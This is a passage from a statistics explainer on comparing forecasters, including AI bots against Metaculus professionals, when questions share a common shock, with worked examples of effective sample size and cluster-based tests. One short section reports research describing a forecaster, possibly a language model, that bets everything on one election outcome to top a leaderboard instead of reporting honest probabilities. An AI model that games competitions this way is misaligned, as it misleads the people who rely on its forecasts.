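Equal exposures to a shared shock don't make it cancel if one group leans the same way on every question. Suppose A forecasts 62 and B forecasts 58 on both benchmarks, and both results would be 60 without a shock, so the groups would be equally accurate. If both results rise to 70, A misses by 8 and B by 12, so A's squared error is 80 lower on each question. If both fall to 50, B's is 80 lower. Adding a hundred benchmarks with the same forecasts and the same shock would leave the mean gap at +80 or −80. The full model of Akgun and colleagues includes a constant for this kind of bias, but they set it to zero to simplify the notation when deriving the gap in squared errors. The invented twenty-question example is a yes/no version of the case this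 leaves out.

When two groups have different exposures to a shock, it can change the gap between their mean squared errors even if their idiosyncratic errors are identical. Both groups face the same outcome, so a surprise that arrives after all the forecasts are final adds the same amount to both errors. Exposures can differ only if the forecasts respond to the shock, perhaps because one group notices early signs of it or updates more quickly during the year. Suppose A's forecasts pick up 40% of the shock and B's pick up none, so that A's exposure is 0.6 and B's is 1. The shock is 10 points, and both groups have idiosyncratic errors of +2 on one benchmark and −2 on the other. A's errors are 8 and 4, and B's are 12 and 8. The gaps in squared error are 80 and 48, with a mean of 64, which equals (1² − 0.6²) × 10².

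A shock of −10 would also give a mean of 64, because squaring removes the sign. A's lead reflects a real skill, but its size depends on the size of the shock. A shock of 2 points would give a mean gap of only 2.56. The ranking can also change if B is better at the details of individual questions. If the idiosyncratic errors have an average square of 25 for A and 9 for B, the average gap over many questions is 0.64f² − 16. B wins when the shock is smaller than 5 points in either direction, and A wins when it is larger. Adding questions would make that year's result more precise, but the result would still depend on a single year's value of f².

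### Growth forecasts and the financial crisis

The 2008 financial crisis was a shared shock that did not fully cancel when two forecasters were compared on the same outcomes. Akgun and colleagues compared the next-year growth forecasts that the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published each summer, using data for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. The crisis surprised both organisations, and the OECD's projections for 2007 to 2012 were systematically too high. Yet the gaps between the two organisations' errors moved together across countries. The largest common factor in the absolute-error gaps fell sharply in 2008 and peaked in 2010. This favoured the OECD in 2008 and the IMF during the recovery in 13 countries, and the reverse in the other 16.

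A statistical criterion indicated six common factors in the gaps, which is probably too many, since it usually overcounted in the small samples that Akgun and colleagues simulated. The evidence for at least some dependence is stronger, because two separate tests rejected the hypothesis that the gaps were unrelated across countries.

This dependence made little difference to the overall comparison. For squared errors, the test statistic was −0.32 when the analysis ignored the common factors and −0.21 when it allowed for them, neither close to significant. One likely reason is that the shocks favoured different organisations in different countries, so their effects partly cancelled out in the average.

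Akgun and colleagues simulated what happens without that offsetting. The forecasters were equally accurate on average, but each of two shared shocks moved nearly all the gaps between them in the same direction. A test that ignored the shocks was meant to wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. With ten periods of data, it did so 48% of the time for ten countries and 80% for 100. Adding countries made the test worse because it reduced the standard error without reducing the effect of the shocks.

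### Listing the direction of disagreement

A reader can check a set of questions for this problem before any of them resolve, using only the forecasts. The check involves noting, for each question, which group is more bullish, meaning that its forecast would benefit more from fast progress.

The more bullish group can give the lower probability. For example, fast progress makes a benchmark record less likely to still stand in December, so the lower forecast on that question is the bullish one. Karger and colleagues give the example of two strongly related questions, whether the main American stock index will reach a record high and whether the United States will enter a recession. A group that is optimistic about the economy will give a higher probability on the first and a lower one on the second. Because the outcomes and the groups' disagreements both tend to go in opposite directions,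 the two score gaps are positively correlated. Looking only at which group gave the higher probability would wrongly suggest that the two questions offset each other.

The count also needs weighting, because some questions respond to the shock much more than others. If a shock changes the probability of yes on question i by Δpᵢ, the expected mean gap under the Brier score changes by

(2/n) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)Δpᵢ

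Suppose A says 60% and B says 40% on the twelve questions about benchmarks, mathematics and coding, and they swap forecasts on the other eight. If fast progress adds 40 percentage points to the chance of yes on each of the twelve and only 5 points on each of the eight, it raises the expected mean gap by 0.088. The increase would have been 0.104 if A were higher on all twenty, so the fairly balanced 12–8 split removes only about 15% of the shock's effect. The values of Δp require judgement, but rough ones are enough to reveal a problem of this size.

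In the invented example, Group A's forecasts are higher on all twenty questions, as the experts' were on the tournament's four AI outcomes, and faster progress makes yes more likely on most or all of those twenty questions. Pairing therefore does not cancel the shock, and the score gaps on any two questions are exactly as correlated as the questions' outcomes.

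## How many independent questions a correlated set is worth

An average of twenty correlated score gaps is less precise than an average of twenty independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise average. Survey statisticians worked out how to calculate it for a similar problem. People who live together tend to give similar answers, so interviewing five members of one household reveals less about a country than interviewing five strangers.

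### The variance of a correlated average

Suppose that every score gap has the same variance, σ², and that any two gaps have the same correlation, ρ, known as the intraclass correlation. The n questions then contribute n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². The variance of the mean gap is

Var(d̄) = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For independent questions the variance would be σ²/n. The factor in the last pair of brackets is the design effect, which is how many times larger the correlation makes it. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

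effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the same formula for a language model's repeated attempts at one problem, crediting the statisticians Kish and Cochran. They call the limit the correlation ceiling. The table gives the effective sample size for several values of n and ρ.

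| Questions | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling | 20 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.3, twenty questions are worth 3.0 independent ones, and eighty more raise that only to 3.3. A twenty-first question would add about 0.015. The first few questions provide most of the precision, since a set reaches half its maximum effective size at (1 − ρ)/ρ questions, or between two and three here.

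Real correlations vary from pair to pair. Bay and Yearick show that if every item has the same variance, the formula still holds with ρ as the average correlation over all pairs.

In the invented example, each score gap is either +0.20 or −0.20. If the two groups are equally accurate in the long run, both values are equally likely and σ is 0.20. With ρ = 0.3, the variance of the mean gap is (0.04/20) × 6.7, or 0.0134, and the standard error is 0.116. Group A's lead of 0.12 is then 1.04 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.30.

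The value of 0.3 for ρ is an assumption, but with σ = 0.20, Group A's lead stops being significant at the 5% level once ρ exceeds about 0.046.

In the earlier illustration with fast and slow years, the correlation between two outcomes is the square of the difference between a question's chances in the two kinds of year. Chances of 77% and 23% give a correlation of about 0.3. A correlation of 0.046 is much weaker and requires only 61% and 39%. Anyone who thinks a typical question's chances would be more than 22 percentage points higher in a fast year than in a slow one should not regard the 16–4 result as significant.

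### Why the spread within the sample is too small

A naive test leaves out the design effect, and it also underestimates σ. It measures σ from how far the gaps lie from their own mean. A shock that moves every gap by the same amount moves the mean by that amount too, so it leaves those distances unchanged. On average, the sample variance is

E[s²] = σ²(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.3 and twenty questions, the sample variance averages 70% of σ², and the variance of the mean gap is 6.7 times what it would be if the questions were independent. The true variance of the mean gap is therefore about 6.7/0.7, or 9.6, times the naive estimate, and the naive standard error is too small by a factor of about 3.1.

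With twenty questions, a difference is significant under a naive test when the t statistic is beyond 2.09 in either direction. That threshold is only 0.68 correct standard errors, because the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 3.1. If the gaps are normally distributed and the groups are equally accurate, the test will give a false positive 51% of the time instead of 5%. With 100 questions, the false positive rate is 76%.

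The problem is easiest to see when both groups give constant forecasts, because a more lopsided year then produces a smaller spread. If ten of the twenty questions resolve yes, the standard deviation of the gaps is 0.205. With the actual sixteen it is 0.164, and with nineteen it would be 0.089, giving a t statistic of 9. If all twenty resolved yes, the spread would be zero and the t statistic infinite. A strong common shock is the most likely cause of such a year, yet that is when the naive test gives its smallest p-value.

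### Disagreements in both directions

The design effect above assumes that one group is more bullish on every question. For a mixture, let S be the number of questions on which A gives the higher probability minus the number on which B does, and suppose that fast progress makes yes more likely on all of them. If all the disagreements are equally large, the covariances add up to ρσ²(S² − n) instead of ρσ²(n² − n), and

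Var(d̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 − ρ + ρS²/n]

With twenty questions and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 3.0 if A is higher on all of them and 9.1 if A is higher on fifteen. With a 12–8 split it is 21.3, and with an even split it is 28.6, more than the actual number of questions, because the shock's effects cancel. If a coin toss decided which group was higher on each question, S² would average n and the correlation would not reduce the effective sample size on average.

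The formula requires all questions to respond equally to the shock. Those in the earlier 12–8 split did not, and that split removed only about 15% of the shock's effect.

A lopsided count is also harmless when the questions have nothing in common. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared one bot with the median forecast of ten professionals, and published the bot's five best and five worst questions relative to the professionals. The bot had given the lower probability on all ten, so S was −10. The questions covered subjects such as Miami's temperature, house prices in Virginia and the American cabinet, so no single event could settle them together. Five resolved yes and five resolved no.

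### Where a value for ρ can come from

A single period's results contain some information about correlation within clusters. The usual estimate compares the spread between cluster averages with the spread inside clusters. The example has five clusters of four, and the variance inside them is 0.016. If clustering made no difference, four times the variance of the cluster averages would come out at about the same figure, but it is 0.068. The estimated intraclass correlation is

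(0.068 − 0.016) / (0.068 + 3 × 0.016) = 0.45

If the clusters are independent of one another, the design effect depends on the four questions in each cluster, not all twenty. It is 1 + 3 × 0.45, or 2.35, and the effective sample size is 8.5. With σ = 0.20, Group A's lead is then 1.75 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.08. However, five clusters are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.90, which corresponds to effective sample sizes from 18 down to 5.

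A larger problem is that this method cannot detect a correlation shared by every question. Suppose a shock also creates a correlation of 0.3 between questions in different clusters. The shock moves all five cluster averages together, so comparing them still gives a correlation of 0.45 inside clusters. The true correlation inside clusters would be 0.61 and the average over all pairs 0.35, which reduces the effective sample size from 8.5 to 2.6. The two cases are indistinguishable in one year's scores, because a shock that adds 0.10 to every gap looks the same as an extra 0.10 of skill.

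Results from earlier periods can reveal the shared part, because a common shock makes the mean gap vary more from one period to the next. If V is the variance of the mean gap across periods, rearranging the variance formula gives

ρ = (nV/σ² − 1) / (n − 1)

Suppose the same two groups had answered twenty similar questions in each of five earlier years, with mean gaps of +0.14, −0.12, +0.06, −0.08 and +0.10. V would be 0.013 and ρ would be 0.29. Even with these data, a 95% interval for ρ would run from about 0.07 to its maximum of 1. Few pairs of groups have a comparable record, and AI questions that were uncertain three years ago are usually settled today, so the old and new sets would not be very similar.

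Organisers can instead ask for a joint forecast before the questions resolve. For two questions with even odds, they could ask how likely the second is to resolve yes if the first one does. The answer should be 0.5 + ρ/2, where ρ is the correlation, so an answer of 65% implies a correlation of 0.3. Answers of 60% and 70% imply correlations of 0.2 and 0.4, which give a set of twenty questions effective sample sizes of 4.2 and 2.3. These sizes differ widely, but both are far below twenty. The forecasters may also misjudge how closely the questions are linked.

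People who think in terms of the underlying driver may overestimate the correlation between yes/no answers, because the answers correlate less than the surprises behind them. If the surprises in two benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.6 and both questions have even odds, the arcsine formula given earlier puts the correlation between the answers at 0.41. If each question has a 10% chance of resolving yes, the correlation is about 0.32. For twenty questions with even odds, using 0.6 gives an effective sample size of 1.6, while the correct 0.41 gives 2.3.

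If the surprises are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the answers is one third, and every total from zero to twenty yes answers is equally likely. A split of 16–4 or wider covers ten of the 21 possible totals, so it happens 48% of the time, but the standard-error method gives a p-value of 0.32. When a shock dominates, p-values from an effective sample size are only approximate because the mean gap does not follow a normal distribution. The 0.30 calculated above for the example is therefore probably too low.

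### Metaculus' weights for related questions

Organisers who cannot estimate a correlation may still know which questions belong together. Metaculus uses this knowledge to assign weights. An independent question has a weight of 1, and each question in a group of N logically related ones has a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Metaculus counts three related questions as 1.5 in total. When it repeats a question, the second version has a weight of one half, the third one third, and so on. The staff use their judgement for questions that are similar but not logically related, such as those about Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's favourability ratings on two dates. In the first tournament, about 40% of questions had a weight of 1 and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

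Metaculus presents the formula as a reasonable choice and does not derive it from a correlation. Setting a group's total weight equal to its effective sample size gives the correlation the formula implies. The last column of the table gives a comparison for one common kind of group, questions about a series of thresholds for the same quantity.

| Questions in group | Total weight | Implied ρ | Effective size of a series of thresholds |
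|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 0.21 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 5.9 | 0.16 | 2.0 |

For the last column, suppose that N thresholds divide the possible results into N + 1 equally likely ranges, and that one group of forecasters gives a probability that is higher by the same amount at every threshold. The effective sample size is then 2N/(N + 1), which never exceeds 2. Metaculus' formula gives the same answer for three thresholds but too large a value for long series. The error was probably small, because the largest question group in the first tournament had six questions. For other kinds of question groups, such as the fifteen mpox questions, the formula's value of 3.75 may be closer to the truth, since countries differ in their exposure to an outbreak.

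In its t test, Metaculus divides the weighted standard deviation by the square root of the total weight instead of the square root of the number of questions. It takes the significance threshold from a t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the total weight minus one. In the invented example, each cluster of four would count as 1.86 questions and the whole set as 9.3. The t statistic would fall from 3.27 to 2.23, and the p-value would rise from 0.004 to slightly above 0.05.

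Metaculus checked the method with a weighted bootstrap, which selects questions with probability proportional to their weights and makes as many draws as the total weight. The bootstrap was less cautious than the t test, though the staff had expected the opposite. One bot's 95% interval against the professionals ran from −14 to 28 with the t test and from −8 to 20 with the bootstrap. For a bot with only five weighted questions, the interval ran from −115 to 130 with the t test and from −4 to 10 with the bootstrap. Metaculus therefore made the t test its standard method.

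For larger samples the two methods agreed fairly well, which Metaculus found reassuring. The agreement is good evidence that unusually large scores were not distorting the t test, but not that the weights were right, because both methods used the same weights and otherwise treated the questions as independent. A bootstrap that draws whole clusters would instead assume that the clusters are independent of each other.

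Weights also change the average score. One of Metaculus' own bots had lost more than 25 points on each of three questions about geomagnetic storms. Counting them as 1.5 questions helped move the bot from 13th to 6th place. Another bot, which had answered more than 100 questions, fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus expects such differences to disappear as the number of questions grows. That is plausible for the rankings if the groups stay small, but the standard error still needs correcting, since 3,000 questions in groups of three count as only 1,500.

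Weights work best when organisers can see in advance that questions are connected, as with thresholds or repeated questions. They miss a shock that affects the whole period, because the method treats separate groups as independent even when their drivers are similar. Metaculus acknowledges that its weights do not capture the full covariance between questions. If the shock described earlier also linked the example's five clusters, the twenty questions would be worth 2.6 independent ones instead of 9.3.

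### Bots against professionals, 2024 to 2026

Metaculus has used its approach in five comparisons between a team of bots and ten professional forecasters. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability, so a negative average means that the professionals did better. For scale, a forecaster who randomly says 30% or 70% when the true probability is always 50% would average about −9 against a perfect forecaster.

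| Season | Questions | Treatment of related questions | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 113 (weighted) | Weights | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | 96 (weighted) | Weights | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | 96 | Selected by hand | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | 93 | Random sample | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
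| Spring 2026 | 99 | Random sample | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* reports a p-value of 0.036 from the weighted t test for the first season. In the second season, the 122 questions that the professionals answered had a total weight of only 96, and Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.079.

From 2025 onwards, every question in the comparison with professionals had a weight of 1. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* explains that staff chose that season's questions by hand to cover varied themes and avoid correlated outcomes. The following season, Metaculus sampled the comparison questions at random from the bots' questions. Metaculus also began to ask for numbers directly instead of splitting a quantity into several yes/no thresholds, which removed one of the main reasons for weighting.

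By spring 2026, weights affected only the bot-only questions, which were used to choose the bot team. Metaculus repeated the selection without weights and got the same top ten, with eighth and tenth place swapped. It did not adjust the main comparison for correlation. The professionals' lead of 1.25 points had a one-sided p-value of 0.247, and any positive correlation that the test missed would make the lead even less significant. An average correlation of 0.02 between score gaps would reduce the 99 questions to an effective 33 and widen the interval to roughly −7.5 to 5.0.

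The professionals' earlier wins are more vulnerable to this objection. The spring 2025 result had a one-sided p-value of 0.00001, but an average correlation of about 0.05 would be enough to make its 95% interval include zero. An average correlation of 0.02 would be enough for the season before.

Such a correlation may not exist. The questions cover politics, sport, health, the economy and the climate, so most pairs are probably nearly unrelated. The results by season offer a rough check. The averages for the first four seasons, which Metaculus (2026) lists together, have a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 5.0 points, so the averages varied about as much as they would if the questions were independent. However, four seasons are too few to rule out a correlation as high as 0.12, and the bots changed between seasons. The result also doesn't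 apply to a tournament about AI alone, whose questions have much more in common.

The spring 2026 interval is less than half as wide as the others, although the number of questions is similar. This is probably because the bots' forecasts had moved closer to the professionals', which made the score gaps smaller.

### Competitions that one hidden event can decide

A shared shock also affects how people forecast when only the best score wins. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a forecaster who in September 2024 answers many questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners of the presidential election, but one who only wants to come first should pick one candidate and answer every question as if that candidate were certain to win. This gamble has a 50% chance of being right,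 so it is more likely than honest forecasting to get the best score. It is unclear whether current language models forecast this way, but in a large field some will have such a bias by accident, and the one whose bias matches events will look best.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, each question has a two-thirds chance of resolving yes, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. One forecaster always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and a third says 1/2, the correct probability before anyone sees the coin. On the logarithmic score, where higher is better, the first averages −0.64 after heads and −0.87 after tails, while the third averages −0.69 either way. The third forecaster does better over many periods, but in a single period with enough questions it always loses to one of the others.

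The chances differ by 1/3, so the outcomes have a correlation of 1/9, and even an unlimited number of questions is worth only nine independent ones. If there are 500 questions and the coin lands heads, a naive test comparing the forecaster who says 2/3 with the honest one would give an average t statistic of about 3.9 in favour of the one who says 2/3, even though that forecaster is worse. Groups A and B, with their constant 60% and 40%, resemble the two gamblers.

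Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, with hidden chances of 1/4 and 3/4. They describe it as having only one underlying event, although the effective sample size can reach four. Both descriptions are correct, because the effective sample size measures the precision of an average, not the number of shocks. A single shock that moves every chance between 25% and 75% adds a quarter as much variance as one that settles every question outright, so the average is as precise as one from four independent questions.

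Their main result concerns a competition that chooses its winner by a weighted lottery, which reduces the reward for gambling because a small lead in the scores only slightly raises the chance of winning. They prove that, with enough events, the lottery will probably choose a forecaster close to the best, even when the events are correlated in limited ways. Each event may depend strongly on a block of at most b events, including itself, but learning every result outside the block must barely change the event's probability. In a national election, for instance, the races within one state could form a block if the national swing is small.

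For n forecasters, an allowed shortfall in accuracy of ε and a failure probability of δ, the number of events that guarantees success is

400b² ln(8n/δ) / ε²

With two forecasters, a shortfall of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 231,000 independent events, or 3.7 million events in blocks of four. These numbers come from a worst-case proof and are far higher than most competitions would need. For separate blocks of b perfectly correlated events, the design effect is b, so b times as many events would be enough, rather than b² times as many.

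The condition on results outside the block rules out a strong common shock. With a shortfall of 0.1, those results must change an event's probability by less than half a percentage point. In the illustration with fast and slow years, learning the other answers would move a question's probability from 50% to nearly 90% or 10%, so each block would have to include almost every question in the set to meet the condition. But when b is as large as the number of questions, the formula requires the set to contain more than 400 times the square of that number, so no set can be large enough.

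## Cluster bootstrap and other tests that resample whole groups of questions

The cluster bootstrap also sorts questions into groups, and it needs no estimate of the correlation between score gaps. The analyst decides which questions belong together and then resamples whole groups. Questions in the same group stay together in every resampled data set, which preserves any correlation among them.

### Resampling questions and resampling clusters

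The ordinary question bootstrap has four steps:

1. Calculate the score gap on each of the n questions.
2. Draw n gaps at random with replacement, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all.
3. Record the mean of the gaps drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recorded means is the percentile interval.

This procedure assumes that the questions are independent draws from a larger pool. In the running example, each draw has an 80% chance of picking a question that resolved yes. The mean is zero or less only if ten or fewer of the twenty draws pick such a question, which happens about 0.3% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.18, so Group A's lead looks secure.

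The cluster bootstrap differs in what the analyst draws:

1. Sort the questions into clusters, ideally before anybody knows the answers.
2. Draw clusters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeping all the questions in each one.
3. Record the mean gap over all the questions drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the means.

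This version allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, but it assumes that the clusters are independent draws from a larger pool. The example has five clusters, with mean gaps of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. Drawing five with replacement gives 3,125 equally likely resamples, few enough to count without simulation. The mean is below zero in 31 of them and exactly zero in another 60, for a total of 2.9%, about ten times the share under the question bootstrap. The 95% percentile interval runs from exactly 0 to 0.20.

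A result this close to the significance threshold can depend on how the analyst calculates the interval. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduces a forecasting benchmark for language models called Prophet Arena, applies an ordinary bootstrap to individual scores. It then uses an interval centered on the observed mean and just wide enough to cover 95% of the bootstrap means. Applied to the five clusters, this rule gives an interval from 0.02 to 0.22. The interval now excludes zero, and its upper end is higher than any score gap in the example could be.

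Such details matter less when there are many clusters. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four language models by comparing their research proposals in pairs. Each model contributed one proposal for each of 200 small collections of related papers, which gives six pairs per collection. Resampling the 200 collections instead of the 1,200 pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, depending on the model. By the design effect formula, this widening corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.12 within a collection. The models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

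### Why a few clusters are not enough

With k clusters, the number of distinct resamples is

(2k − 1)! / [k! (k − 1)!]

The cluster bootstrap has 126 distinct resamples with five clusters and 10 with three. If all three clusters favour the same group, so do all ten resamples, and the bootstrap gives a p-value of zero however small the lead is. Three independent clusters, each equally likely to favour either group, all favour the same one 25% of the time, so a test meant to produce 5% false positives would produce at least 25%.

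The bootstrap means also vary too little. In the example their standard deviation is 0.052, whereas the usual standard error formula, which divides by one less than the number of clusters, gives 0.058. The percentile interval also doesn't account for how poorly five clusters estimate the variation between clusters. The table shows how often an interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on either side of the mean would wrongly exclude zero, assuming independent clusters of equal size with normally distributed means.

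| Clusters | False positives (should be 5%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 7% |

Economists face the same problem in data grouped by state or school. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller warn in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (2007) that standard tests can give too many false positives when the data have 5 to 30 clusters. In their simulations, better bootstrap methods could reduce a 10% false positive rate to the intended 5%.

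No number of clusters is safe in every case, because a few large clusters can dominate the result. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), reports that tests can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200 dissimilar ones. In an extreme simulation it cites, one cluster held half the observations, and a test with an intended false positive rate of 5% had an actual rate approaching 50%, even with 201 clusters. Unequal clusters also cause a problem specific to the cluster bootstrap, because the number of questions in a resample depends on how often the large clusters are drawn.

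### Tests for a small number of clusters

The simplest remedy is a cluster-robust standard error with a more demanding threshold for significance. The analyst adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each cluster before squaring them, which retains the covariances that the naive formula leaves out. For G clusters of equal size, with means d̄_g, the standard error is

√[ Σ(d̄_g − d̄)² / (G(G − 1)) ]

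In the example, this standard error is √(0.068/20), or 0.058, compared with a naive one of 0.037. The t statistic is 0.12/0.058, or 2.06. Because the standard error comes from only five numbers, the right comparison is a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.11 and a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.28. A normal distribution would give a p-value of 0.04.

Ibragimov and Müller proposed a test that is identical in this example. It makes a separate estimate for each cluster, then applies an ordinary t test to those estimates. It counts clusters equally whatever their size, whereas a mean over all questions gives larger clusters more weight. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of related methods, the test's false positive rate at the 5% level stays at or below 5% with as few as two clusters, even if some clusters are much noisier than others.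 This guarantee can make the test too cautious when the noise is very uneven.

The guarantee also requires the cluster estimates to be approximately normal. Averages of many weakly related questions tend to be normal, but MacKinnon and colleagues point out that this may not hold if a single shock affects a whole cluster, because adding questions doesn't average the shock away. The cluster means are then normal only if the shock is. Four yes/no questions that nearly always resolve together have a mean close to either +0.2 or −0.2, so the distribution of that mean is far from normal.

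A sign-flip test, developed by Canay, Romano and Shaikh, doesn't assume normality. If the groups are equally accurate and the gaps are symmetric around zero, a cluster mean of +0.2 was as likely as one of −0.2. The analyst tries every combination of plus and minus signs for the cluster means and counts how many give an overall mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five clusters have 32 combinations. The five means in the example add up to 0.6. With all five signs positive the sum would be 0.8, and making either of the two smallest negative gives 0.6. Reversing every sign in these three combinations gives three more, so the p-value is 6/32, or 0.19.

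The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^G, because reversing every sign always gives an equally extreme result. With five clusters it is 0.0625, so the test can't reach significance at the 5% level even if Group A wins all of them. With six it is 0.031, which requires all six to favour the same group. The version in *Randomization Inference* avoids this limit by breaking ties at random. If five out of five clusters favoured A, it would declare the result significant 80% of the time. This makes the false positive rate exactly 5%, but few readers would accept a finding that depended on a random draw.

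The sign-flip test's symmetry assumption can fail for forecasts of unlikely events. Suppose Group A says 10%, Group B says 2% and the true probability is 6%, so that the two are equally accurate on average. B's Brier score is 0.0096 better than A's when the event doesn't happen and 0.1504 worse when it does. With six independent clusters of one question each, there is a 69% chance that none of the events happens. B then scores better in every cluster, and the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.031 even though there is no true difference in average accuracy. According to *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019), a closely related test requires cluster errors to be independent and symmetric, and also similar to one another when there are few clusters.

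The wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron and colleagues introduced, extends the idea to regressions. The analyst fits the model with the null hypothesis imposed, multiplies all the errors in each cluster by the same random sign, and recalculates the t statistic from the altered data. For a plain mean and a null hypothesis of zero, the errors are the score gaps themselves, so the procedure just flips the signs of whole clusters. With five clusters there are again only 32 possible data sets, and the p-value depends on how ties are counted. The formula that MacKinnon and colleagues give counts only t statistics larger than the real one, which gives a p-value of 2/32, or 0.06. Including ties gives 0.19, as before. Drawing the random multipliers from six values instead of two raises the number of possible data sets to 7,776 and largely solves this problem.

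MacKinnon and colleagues recommend some form of the wild cluster bootstrap for almost every regression with clustered data, partly because it keeps the cluster sizes fixed in every resample. It can still fail if a few clusters are enormous. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the wild cluster bootstrap is inconsistent, so adding clusters need not make it accurate, when cluster totals have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite. Brier score gaps are never larger than 1, so only very uneven cluster sizes could produce such totals, but logarithmic scores have no such limit.

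None of these methods corrects for a shock that affects all the clusters. If the five cluster means were normally distributed with a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the t test on them would give false positives about 19% of the time. An analyst with results from many years could use the years as clusters, as Diebold–Mariano tests in effect do, but results from a single year would provide only one cluster.

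### Resampling forecasters as well as questions

The tests above treat the two groups' forecasts as fixed, although different recruits would have given somewhat different answers. Some researchers resample the forecasters instead. Suppose each group in the example has 50 members, its forecast is the mean of theirs, and members' general optimism about AI varies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the analyst redraws the members of both groups and recalculates the twenty score gaps each time, the standard error is about 0.019. With 500 members in each group, the standard error would be 0.006, and A's lead would be twenty standard errors from zero.

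That number shows that other people recruited in the same way would almost certainly also have put A ahead on these twenty questions in this year. But every resample uses the same outcomes, so the calculation doesn't show how the groups would compare on other questions or in a slower year.

Resampling both forecasters and questions requires care because the two are crossed, meaning that many forecasters answer the same questions. A nested design, such as pupils within schools, is simpler because the analyst can draw schools and then draw pupils separately within each. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a nested bootstrap, drawing from 53 top-level units and then from the cases within each one. It notes that this corrects for the main source of dependence but isn't a full two-way resample, because the units share cases. In a forecasting comparison, drawing a separate set of questions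 for each forecaster would be a serious mistake, because a surprising outcome affects everyone who answered that question, and separate draws would let such surprises average out across forecasters.

The two-way method draws each side once:

1. Draw forecasters with replacement, separately within each group.
2. Draw questions or clusters of questions with replacement, using the same draw for everybody.
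3. Recalculate each group's forecasts from the members drawn, score them on the questions drawn, and record the mean gap.
4. Repeat many times.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explained that the counts multiply. If a resample draws a participant twice and an item three times, it includes that participant's response to that item six times. Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) named the method and showed that it works even when many participants skip many items.

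*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap for crossed data can be exact. Resampling the two crossed factors independently slightly overstates the variance, which makes a test of who forecasts better less likely to find a false difference.

In the example, combining the 0.019 for forecasters with the 0.058 for clusters gives a standard error of about 0.061, so allowing for recruitment adds very little once the analyst has allowed for clusters.

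### Choosing the clusters

Organisers can group AI questions by topic, driver, data source or resolution date. Topics are the easiest to assign, but two topics may depend on the same driver. Grouping by driver best reflects the cause of the correlation, but it requires more judgement and usually leaves fewer clusters. A shared data source matters when questions resolve from the same leaderboard, because one late update or change of method can affect them all. Questions with the same resolution date share the effects of release timing.

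The example's five clusters are topics. Benchmarks, mathematics and coding agents arguably have the same driver, so an analyst could merge them into one cluster of twelve questions and leave the other two clusters at four questions each. The table compares the results, using a cluster-robust t test in the lower two rows.

| How questions are grouped | Independent units | Bootstrap means at or below zero | t test p-value | Sign-flip p-value |
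|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 20 | 0.3% | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| By topic | 5 | 2.9% | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| By driver | 3 | 14.8% | 0.27 | 0.75 |

If the pace of AI progress also drives computing investment and adoption, all twenty questions belong in one cluster, and a test that resamples clusters is impossible.

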